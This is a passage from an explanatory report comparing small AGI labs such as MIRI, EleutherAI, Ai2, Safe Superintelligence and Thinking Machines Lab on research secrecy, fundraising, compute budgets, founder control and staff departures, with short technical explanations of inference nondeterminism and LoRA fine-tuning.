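Conjecture's later output gives little idea of how well its rules worked, because outsiders cannot know what it successfully kept secret. In 2023 the company released a transcription product and described a research programme called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for building software out of language models in small parts that a programmer can check. Some of its people had meanwhile moved into advocacy, as MIRI's had. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded the campaign group ControlAI.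 In 2024 he, Leahy, Alfour and two others published *The Compendium*, a long argument that the race to AGI threatens human extinction.

### Ai2 releases the whole recipe

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014 and paid for most of its work. It has roughly 200 employees, far fewer than OpenAI but about ten times as many as MIRI's research team had at the end of 2019. Ai2 fully discloses its language models, called OLMo. It publishes the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private, as well as the training code, the weights, intermediate snapshots and the tests it used.

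Ai2 released the first OLMo models, with up to 7 billion weights, in February 2024. It released a version with 32 billion weights in March 2025, and Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, in November 2025. Ai2 reported that the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model performed nearly as well as a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, despite training on about a sixth as much text. The most capable models of the time were far stronger than either.

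Access to the training data allows checks that weights alone do not. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training text that match a model's answer word for word. Users can check whether a surprising claim has a source in that text and whether the model copied it. Researchers can also search the data for test questions, because a high score means little if the model was trained on the answers.

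### Effects on hiring, scrutiny and money

Soares expected MIRI's policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because fewer people would be able to work with the institute before joining. MIRI tried to make up for this with personal contact. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for programmers its recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire, and it didn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience.

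Judging by MIRI's hiring numbers, this mostly worked. At the end of 2017 MIRI set a goal of adding about ten research staff in two years. A year later it was up only two, but by the end of 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, for a research team of 20. These figures do not show who stayed away. They also include people who had accepted jobs on research they could not read beforehand, and MIRI's leaders gave up on the main line of that research about a year later.

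EleutherAI let people try the work before anyone hired them. Phang and colleagues had seen newcomers with little background in computer science become main contributors or lead projects within weeks. Keeping volunteers was harder. Some lost interest or delivered late or not at all, and the best were always tempted to leave for paid jobs. Although Conjecture was secretive, it benefited from EleutherAI's open recruiting because it could offer salaries to people who had proved themselves on the group's server.

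Openness also exposed EleutherAI to rivals and critics. Better-equipped labs could take an idea from the server and publish it first, and members sometimes had to cite their own old tweets to show they had thought of it earlier. EleutherAI thought openness was worth this risk. A more serious problem was that the Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Because EleutherAI had documented the collection, journalists could identify the titles in 2023, and authors used this information in complaints against companies that had trained on Books3. Developers that did not disclose their training data were harder to hold to account.

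MIRI's critics had almost nothing to examine. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum LessWrong, commented under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) that closed research was bad for outreach and for building the field, though it made sense for a group that needed to concentrate. Donors had a harder problem, because a lab that publishes nothing may have made an important discovery, found nothing, or convinced itself that weak results are too dangerous to share. A few people could read the private work and vouch for it, but donors would then have to trust those readers.

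Even MIRI's published research had been hard to judge. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the funder gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, partly because it struggled to evaluate the work's technical quality. A year later it awarded $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction paper. The paper thus helped win over MIRI's most important donor shortly before MIRI stopped publishing most of its results.

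MIRI's first fundraiser after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million, its largest grant to MIRI to that point, and set the amount by pooling a committee's judgements. About two thirds of MIRI's donations that year came from Open Philanthropy. MIRI could keep its research secret and still raise money because a few rich donors already trusted the people involved, and most of them had formed that trust while MIRI was still publishing.

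MIRI did not need another fundraiser until late 2025. According to MIRI, it asked for $6 million and received $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from small donors and the rest from a matching grant. Together with the $10 million it expected to have in reserve, that would cover about 20 months at its projected spending of $8 million a year. In a discussion of the appeal, MIRI said it still wanted donors who would let it try unusual projects without "exhaustive justification of each one". Most of its work was public by then, so the shortfall cannot be blamed on secret research. MIRI did not know how many of its past donors would pay for campaigning.

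EleutherAI and Ai2 raised money from companies that benefit when more people build AI models. A cloud provider that lends processors to an open project gets publicity and, if the models are popular, customers who need somewhere to run them. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million. The total is more than OpenAI's non-profit received in its first four years. Ai2 could take the money and keep publishing everything because Nvidia sells chips to whoever uses the results.

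## Safe Superintelligence, which sells and publishes almost nothing

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) shares almost nothing, although its co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought in 2016 that OpenAI should share its research for the time being, partly because openness helped it to recruit. Sutskever was one of the board members who tried to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, and he left the following May, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* He started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Daniel Levy, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI.

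The founding statement on SSI's website describes a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders planned to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and wrote that their business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever said SSI would build no other products on the way. He said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, not the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation.

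### Three investments

SSI has raised about $8 billion, if press reports of its latest deal are right. SSI's *Updates* (2025) announced the first $1 billion in September 2024. The encyclopedia entry *Safe Superintelligence Inc* gives the company's valuation at the time as $5 billion. One of the investors was NFDG, the fund that SSI co-founder Gross ran with Nat Friedman.

In spring 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks, according to Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*. A source quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) said Alphabet and Nvidia were among the investors. Sutskever has since confirmed the valuation and a total of $3 billion raised by November 2025.

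Nvidia invested again in July 2026. In a joint announcement, Nvidia and SSI called the investment "substantial" but did not give the amount (NVIDIA, 2026). The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's sources and from a person briefed on the deal, whom Seetharaman quoted for Reuters. Hemmadi (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money* that the companies did not disclose the number of chips either.

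| Date | Amount | Valuation | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) | Company announcement |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Press reports; consistent with Sutskever's later total |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | Not disclosed | Unnamed sources; the companies gave no figure |

The reports of the 2025 round do not specify whether the $32 billion included the new money. For an investment *M* and a valuation *V*, the new investors' share of the company is:

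*M / (V + M) if V excludes the new money; M / V if V includes it*

Investors' $2 billion would have bought 5.9 percent of SSI if the $32 billion valuation excluded the new money, or 6.3 percent if it included it. The $1 billion raised in 2024 would have bought between 17 and 20 percent. Together, the two rounds would have left investors with roughly a quarter of SSI or a little less. DeepMind's three founders held less than a third of their company when Google bought it. SSI's voting rights are not public, but if they roughly follow these shares, Sutskever was in a much better position to refuse a buyer than DeepMind's founders were.

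Nvidia's $5 billion would have bought between 13.5 and 15.6 percent of the company at the 2025 valuation. That valuation, which some reports of the deal repeated, was more than a year old, and Nvidia may have paid a higher price.

### A team of about fifty

SSI had about 20 employees in March 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 50, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Divided among 50 people, $8 billion comes to $160 million each, nearly six times what Discovery Loop raised per person in its seed round.

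Someone considering a job at SSI cannot read its research first. The founders instead offered recruits a chance to do their "life's work" in a small group with no products to distract them. Sutskever's record makes this offer more believable. He helped create AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, and worked on the GPT models and OpenAI's first reasoning model. Much of his reputation rests on papers he published at other organisations, so an unknown founder could hardly recruit the same way.

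Computing power also attracts researchers to SSI. Levy wrote in July 2026 that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled). Each researcher at SSI shares the computers with a few dozen colleagues, and no customers use them.

SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and Fortune (2024) reported that the founders chose both places to recruit the best people. The Tel Aviv office may help SSI as London helped DeepMind, by attracting researchers who don't want to move to California. According to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, only two people at SSI can be publicly verified as former senior staff of the three biggest labs. That is few for such a rich company, though SSI's employees may not advertise where they work.

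### Gross leaves for Meta

Gross was SSI's first chief executive. In the first half of 2025, while the company was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused. Gross left on June 29 and joined Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Sutskever became chief executive, with Levy as president. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," Sutskever wrote to staff and investors.

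That November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why a co-founder would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross had "in some sense" accepted the offer Sutskever had turned down, and had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity", or money he could use soon. He added that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

Gross must have known far more about SSI's prospects than any outsider, so his departure is some evidence against them. But he was an investor and manager, and the technical staff reported to Sutskever. If Sutskever's account is right, the people closest to the research turned down any offers from Meta or were never offered enough. Either way, SSI avoided the kind of losses OpenAI had suffered by 2018, when founding researchers left for better pay.

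### Whether a lab without products can keep up

In the same interview, Sutskever argued that SSI was less outmatched in research than its funding suggested. Its rivals use much of their computing power for inference, or running finished models for customers. They also pay engineers and salespeople, and some of their researchers work on product features. After subtracting these costs, he said, the difference in what is left for research "becomes a lot smaller".

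He also thought that researchers could prove a new idea without the largest computer. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 for any one experiment, and Sutskever reckoned that those would equal about two current ones. Patel replied that people came to trust the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which would do the same. Sutskever agreed about the transformer but maintained that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that its approach was right.

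Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, can be used to test the first part of his argument. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly equal amounts of computing power for research and inference in 2025. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget must have been around $17 billion. Half of that is a little over $8 billion, close to the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI had projected for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

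| Spending on compute | Research and development | Inference | Share for research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The figures for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 come from Epoch AI's analysis of press reports, some of which relied on the companies' own projections. SSI doesn't publish its spending, but a generous guess for 2025 is $1 billion, all of it on computing for research. At that rate the $3 billion would last three years, with nothing left for salaries.

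On this guess, OpenAI's total compute budget in 2025 was about 17 times SSI's, and its budget for research and development was about eight times SSI's. Leaving out inference therefore halves the gap, as Sutskever suggested, but it remains large. For Anthropic, the gap falls from about seven times to four. In 2024, OpenAI used a smaller share of its computing power for inference, so leaving it out would have narrowed the gap even less.

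Patel made much the same objection. He cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large labs divide their computing power among many projects and kinds of data. That helps his case, but OpenAI would have to split its research budget equally among eight projects to bring each down to SSI's level, even if SSI put everything into one. A large lab can also move resources to its most promising project, as OpenAI did when it expanded its work on Dota.

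SSI also could not close most of the gap by postponing the large training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research, which a research lab also needs. Sutskever's argument therefore depends mainly on SSI having better ideas, or at least needing to test fewer bad ones.

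By July 2026 SSI was saying that its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much compute within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This is consistent with what Sutskever had argued eight months earlier, since a lab can test an idea on a small machine and then need a large one to build something with it. It also supports Patel's point that ideas eventually have to work at scale. Sutskever had made a similar turn towards large clusters at OpenAI.

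The tenfold increase also suggests that $1 billion a year was too high a guess, because ten times that would be $10 billion a year, twice the reported $5 billion investment. If SSI spends the $5 billion on computing over two years, and Nvidia's new chips do twice as much work per dollar, its starting budget would have been about $500 million a year. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 would then have been nearly 17 times as large.

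OpenAI's computing power is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that it quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadruples once more while SSI's grows tenfold, the ratio between them will fall by a factor of 2.5. OpenAI would then have about three times as much computing power for research as SSI on the generous guess, or nearly seven times as much on the lower one. Both estimates hold only if OpenAI keeps using half its computing power to serve customers.

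### What Nvidia was allowed to see

Nvidia invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to the joint announcement. Neither company described what Nvidia had seen or named any results. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) called the deal "something of a public validation" for SSI. Nvidia employs people who could judge the research, so its decision to invest is the best public evidence of the research's quality.

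But Nvidia had other reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPU chips, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, so Nvidia was winning a customer from a competitor. SSI also agreed to help Nvidia develop future hardware. Seetharaman reported that the deal came together within weeks, which left little time to evaluate two years of secret work.

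Critics call such deals circular because the chip maker funds its own customers. Suppose SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia hardware that cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make. Nvidia would get $5 billion worth of shares and $5 billion in sales for a net outlay of $1.5 billion, so it would lose at most $1.5 billion if the research failed. SSI may rent some of its computing power from cloud companies, in which case less of the money would return directly to Nvidia, but Globes expected SSI to repay the investment by buying processors.

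Even less is known about what the venture investors saw. At least one knew, or thought he knew, when SSI planned to release its first model, and he told a podcast audience before the company had made the date public.

### Going straight to superintelligence

SSI calls its plan a "straight shot" because the plan skips the weaker products that other labs sell along the way. In Patel's interview, Sutskever defended this mainly as a way to escape the "rat race". Without customers, SSI can avoid the difficult trade-offs of competing in the market and wait until its work is ready. If it found a safety problem, for instance, it could delay a launch without losing sales.

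However, when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." One practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and later surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years. Even if SSI still had all $8 billion and spent only $1 billion a year, it would run out of money in eight years. When asked how the company would make money, he said that it was concentrating on research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself".

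His other reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He thought that even most AI researchers could not properly imagine future systems, and that reading an essay about them was nothing like watching one work. Over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, and he said this might affect SSI's plans. He expected that companies would become much more careful once their systems felt powerful, and that governments and the public would demand action.

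Patel's stronger objection to waiting was that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found failures and corrected them. He asked why superintelligence should be the one technology that developers make safe mostly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the real choice was what to release first.

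He compared the superintelligence he envisioned to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a doctor or a programmer. Such a system would learn much of what it knows after release. This makes Patel's objection harder to answer, because the system SSI tested in the lab would keep changing. SSI would have to continue testing it after release, and a company with no customers would have had little practice at running a system in public.

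### Safety claims without evidence

The founders promised that safety would always remain ahead of capability. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has, because SSI has published no research on what it means by safe, how it tests for safety or how its systems perform. The comparison with nuclear safety is awkward because nuclear operators have to satisfy outside inspectors.

Sutskever has said he would like the first very powerful systems to care about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than making them care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that AIs might eventually make up most sentient beings, so a system with this goal might not give people much weight. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also thinks it would help to limit the power of the strongest systems, though he is not sure how to do so. Other researchers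 can debate these aims, but they cannot tell from them whether SSI knows how to achieve them.

He was more guarded about methods. When Patel asked how a machine might learn as reliably as a person, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". He did not explain the circumstances, but the most likely one is competition, because he also said that when one company releases such a learner, its rivals will find out that something different is possible, even if they cannot see how it works. By that reasoning, a company can reveal something valuable by releasing a product, even if it publishes no paper.

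Secrecy could have some safety benefit if it kept less careful developers from copying SSI's methods. MIRI made a similar argument, but it explained its reasoning at length and later admitted that the secret research had largely failed. SSI has made no comparable public case for its secrecy. It could publish its safety tests and still keep its learning method private, much as OpenAI planned in 2018 to share more safety work while publishing less of everything else. Sutskever expects competing companies to cooperate on safety and eventually adopt similar strategies, which will be difficult if they keep their safety methods secret.

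### The model predicted for August 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or its developer. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, connected the two remarks but noted that rumours about the model's capabilities were unverified.

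Globes reported the next day that the launch was due by early the following week, and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress. It also repeated claims that the model could update its own weights as it read. That would fit Sutskever's interest in systems that keep learning, but the claims came from unnamed experts and a researcher who had tried a model from a company he did not identify.

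SSI had released nothing by the end of August. FutureSearch's comparison of neolabs, which is recent enough to cover a rival's model released on October 16, still describes SSI as a lab that "ships nothing on purpose". FutureSearch's forecasters do not expect SSI to release a frontier model until about 2031. As of early December 2026, SSI does not appear to have released any model or paper. Baker may have been wrong about the plan, or SSI may have changed it.

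## Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes and sells tools early

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, four months after Sutskever. She launched Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in February 2025 and, like him, raised billions of dollars largely on her reputation and her colleagues'. But her company published research and offered customers a service within its first year.

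### Thirty researchers and $2 billion

Murati began talking to investors less than a month after she resigned. She had no clear product in mind and concentrated on hiring, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, Veeravalli's profile for the research arm of the venture firm Contrary. By January 2025 she had five co-founders, all former OpenAI employees: John Schulman, who had also co-founded OpenAI; Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng, both former vice-presidents of research; and the engineers Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. The lab launched with about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee explained the attraction: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

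Murati announced a $2 billion seed round in July 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Nvidia, its rival AMD and the venture firm Accel also invested, as did the government of Albania, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. The round valued the company at about $12 billion, including the new money, so the investors bought roughly a sixth of it. That is about $67 million for each of the original 30 researchers, more than twice what Discovery Loop later raised per person.

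### Murati's votes

Investors got much less control than a sixth of the shares would normally bring. Murati has a deciding vote on the board, weighted so that she always has a majority, and the founding shareholders' votes count 100 times as much as other shareholders', according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*. The company has not published its voting rules. If founding shareholders own a fraction *f* of the shares, their fraction of the votes is:

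*100f / (100f + 1 − f)*

This passes one half when *f* is just under 1 percent. The founding group could therefore sell nearly all of the company and still win any ordinary shareholder vote, as long as its members voted together.

Investors in such a company cannot replace the chief executive or force a sale. They can refuse to put in more money, and they usually negotiate a veto over a few decisions, such as issuing shares that would be repaid before theirs. Murati was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days after its board removed Altman in 2023, but her own board could not remove her. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks. That is a reasonable worry about the industry, but it also applies to her company.

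### Why it counts as an AGI company

Thinking Machines talks about science, collaboration and customisation much more than about AGI. Its stated mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". It qualifies as a small AGI company because it also aims to make AI more "generally capable" and trains its own broad models instead of tools for one trade. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, also grouped it with SSI among new labs building general-purpose models. It is a borderline case because its stated aim is much vaguer than SSI's.

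### Why the same question gets different answers

The lab started a research blog, *Connectionism*, in September 2025. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists posts on training methods, more efficient ways to adapt models and making their output consistent. The first post, on consistency, corrected a common belief about how language models work.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. If it always takes the most probable token, the same question should always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the lab asked a large model from Alibaba to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under this rule and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace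 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

The usual explanation began with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can change the result:

*(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1*

He's team found that a language model's answer to one person can depend on how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. If the graphics processor receives exactly the same batch of requests twice, it gives exactly the same results. The team also found that, when a model is answering questions, the processor hardly ever adds numbers in whatever order its thousands of parallel threads happen to finish, though many engineers had assumed it did.

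The researchers rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that each sum always runs in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new operations were slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

The fix also helps with reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates a model's attempts at a task and another updates the weights. Small numerical differences between the two programs mean that the model learns from attempts a slightly different model made. In the team's experiment, training without any correction for this eventually collapsed, but it ran smoothly once the two programs produced identical results.

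The lab released its code with the post, so other labs could use the result immediately, and the developers of SGLang, free software for running language models, soon built on it. The release revealed little about what Thinking Machines planned to build, however, and a lab can give away an improvement to software that all labs use more easily than a new way to train its best model.

### Renting out the machinery of training

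In October 2025 the lab released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model to a particular job. Fine-tuning a large model normally requires renting many processors, connecting them and restarting the work whenever one fails. With Tinker, customers write a short program on their own computer and the lab runs the heavy calculations on its machines.

Customers build the training process from four commands. The first sends the model a batch of examples and works out how each of the model's adjustable numbers should change to reduce its errors. The second makes those changes. The third has the model produce text, which the customer can score and use for further training. The fourth saves the result, which customers can download and run elsewhere. Customers choose the data, the scoring and the order of the steps, whereas most fine-tuning services from the big labs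 accept a file of examples and hide the rest of the process.

Tinker keeps this affordable with a method called LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves each of the model's large grids of weights, *W*, as it is and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Because *W* never changes, many customers can share one copy of the model, each with their own small additions. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., 2025), a post on the lab's blog, reports that the method matches full fine-tuning on the amounts of data most customers have. The method falls behind when there is more to learn than the small grids can hold.

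Early users of Tinker included research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. The Stanford group used it to raise a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15 to 50 percent, according to Veeravalli.

Tinker could earn money before the lab had its own model because it worked with other developers' open-weight models, including those of Meta and Alibaba. Customers were paying for computing and the engineering around it. The prices are low. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives a training price of $1.50 per million tokens for one of the lab's recent models, so three training passes over 10 million tokens would cost $45. To take in $100 million a year at that price, the lab would have to process about 67 trillion tokens, more than it used to train its first model. Some models cost more and customers also pay to generate text, but fine-tuning alone is unlikely to pay for frontier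 research. The lab has not published its revenue.

### Inkling

On July 15, 2026, the lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Inkling has 975 billion weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any one token. Inkling uses about 41 billion weights for each token, so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its weights, but the machine running it still has to hold all 975 billion in memory.

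The lab published the model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customisation. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored the model 41 on its index of general ability. The model ranked highest among American open-weight models, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but trailed Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 on some tests, according to NeuronFeed.

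The lab was less open about how it made Inkling. In *Inkling*, his blog post on the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the technical description was much shorter than he expected from an American lab, and that the document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it". Ai2, by contrast, publishes the training data itself. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines also relied on other labs' open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, for data used in the last phase of training.

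Three more models followed within about four months.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total weights | Used at a time | Terms at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open weights |
| Inkling-Small | July 30 | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open weights |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 594 billion | 17 billion | Tinker only; open weights to follow |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | Open weights |

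Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 on the firm's index, compared with 13 for Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since July, so these scores are not comparable with the original Inkling's 41. Inkling 2 Small matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and cost $1.18 per task, compared with $7.77 for the Google model. It would rank first among open-weight models from outside China once its weights were released.

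Thinking Machines Lab at first held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but for a much shorter time. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the lab planned to publish them the following week, after outsiders had finished testing the model's safety. Publication may have taken longer than planned, because TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), which describes the release of November 20, still presented the Mini as the model that a team could download.

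### Who left, and why

In August 2025 Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's researchers. It reportedly offered Tulloch a package worth $1.5 billion over several years. Everyone refused at first, but Tulloch accepted an offer from Meta in October, the month Tinker came out.

By his own account, Zoph, by then the lab's chief technology officer, contacted Altman that month about returning to OpenAI. In the week of January 12, 2026, he, Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz met Murati. They told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with his recent productivity. Veeravalli reports that all three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta.

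On January 14 Murati announced that Soumith Chintala would replace Zoph. Less than an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were joining OpenAI.

Murati told her staff that the lab had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a press report. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that she had fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the ethical concerns. Unnamed executives at the lab later said that his work had suffered since the previous summer, after a dispute involving a relationship with a colleague. The accounts agree that he was planning to leave but conflict over whether that plan or misconduct led to his dismissal. Nobody has published evidence that would settle it.

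Two more researchers left that week, at least one of them for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over an unclear product plan, and suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt the lab's fundraising. Metz soon left OpenAI, and Meta had hired him by August 25, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). In November the Russian business site RB.RU reported that a third of the lab's team had left, some of them for Meta (Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

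### What vesting and California law allow

Start-ups try to keep people through vesting, which means that employees earn their shares gradually. In the usual arrangement they earn nothing for a year, then a quarter of the shares at once, and the rest in monthly steps over three more years. After *m* months the fraction earned is:

*0 if m is less than 12; m / 48 if m is between 12 and 48*

Founders generally accept a similar schedule, and the company can buy back any shares they have not yet earned. Tulloch left about eight months after the lab's launch, and Zoph and Metz after eleven. If the usual schedule had started at the launch, all three would have left with no shares. Their terms are not public, and founders often get credit for work before a launch.

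Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them, but a rich competitor can make up for the loss. Someone with 1 percent of a company worth $12 billion would earn $30 million worth of shares a year, but might be unable to sell them for a long time. Meta, whose shares are publicly traded, reportedly offered several of the lab's researchers more than $200 million. Google and Meta have also shortened their vesting schedules for AI researchers, some of whom can sell shares within months.

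In many places, an employer could also require staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California law makes these agreements void. The main exception is for people who sell a business or their stake in one, so a company that buys a start-up can hold its founders to a non-compete. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for employers to try to enforce a non-compete in California that an employee signed in another state. Thinking Machines therefore could not make Zoph wait before he joined OpenAI.

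A company can still sue a former employee who takes confidential files or uses its trade secrets. But California's courts don't accept the argument that someone will inevitably use those secrets in a similar job, so the company needs evidence that the person has used them or is about to. In practice, the law protects documents and code better than a researcher's memory of which experiments failed. The same rules had helped Murati in 2025, when she hired 20 people from OpenAI.

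### A gigawatt of chips

In March 2026 the lab and Nvidia announced that they would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting early in 2027. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size, according to Thinking Machines Lab (2026). The lab made a separate agreement with Google Cloud in 2026, so it gets part of its computing from a company that competes with it for researchers.

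Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion to $12 billion a year before electricity, at least five times the lab's seed round. Someone else will probably own most of the equipment and rent it to the lab, but the rent has to cover the same costs.

The lab has been trying to raise more money since late 2025. It first sought a valuation of $50 billion or more, and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that the January departures unsettled investors. That attempt failed, according to Park on Forkast. In September 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The article first put the amount at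 $1 billion or more, then revised it to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors.

At a $40 billion valuation, that money would buy between 11 and 13 percent of the company. On Huang's figures, it would pay for only about five to seven months of a full gigawatt. On November 6, RB.RU described the round as still in preparation, and the lab does not appear to have announced it by early December.

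### Whether openness kept people

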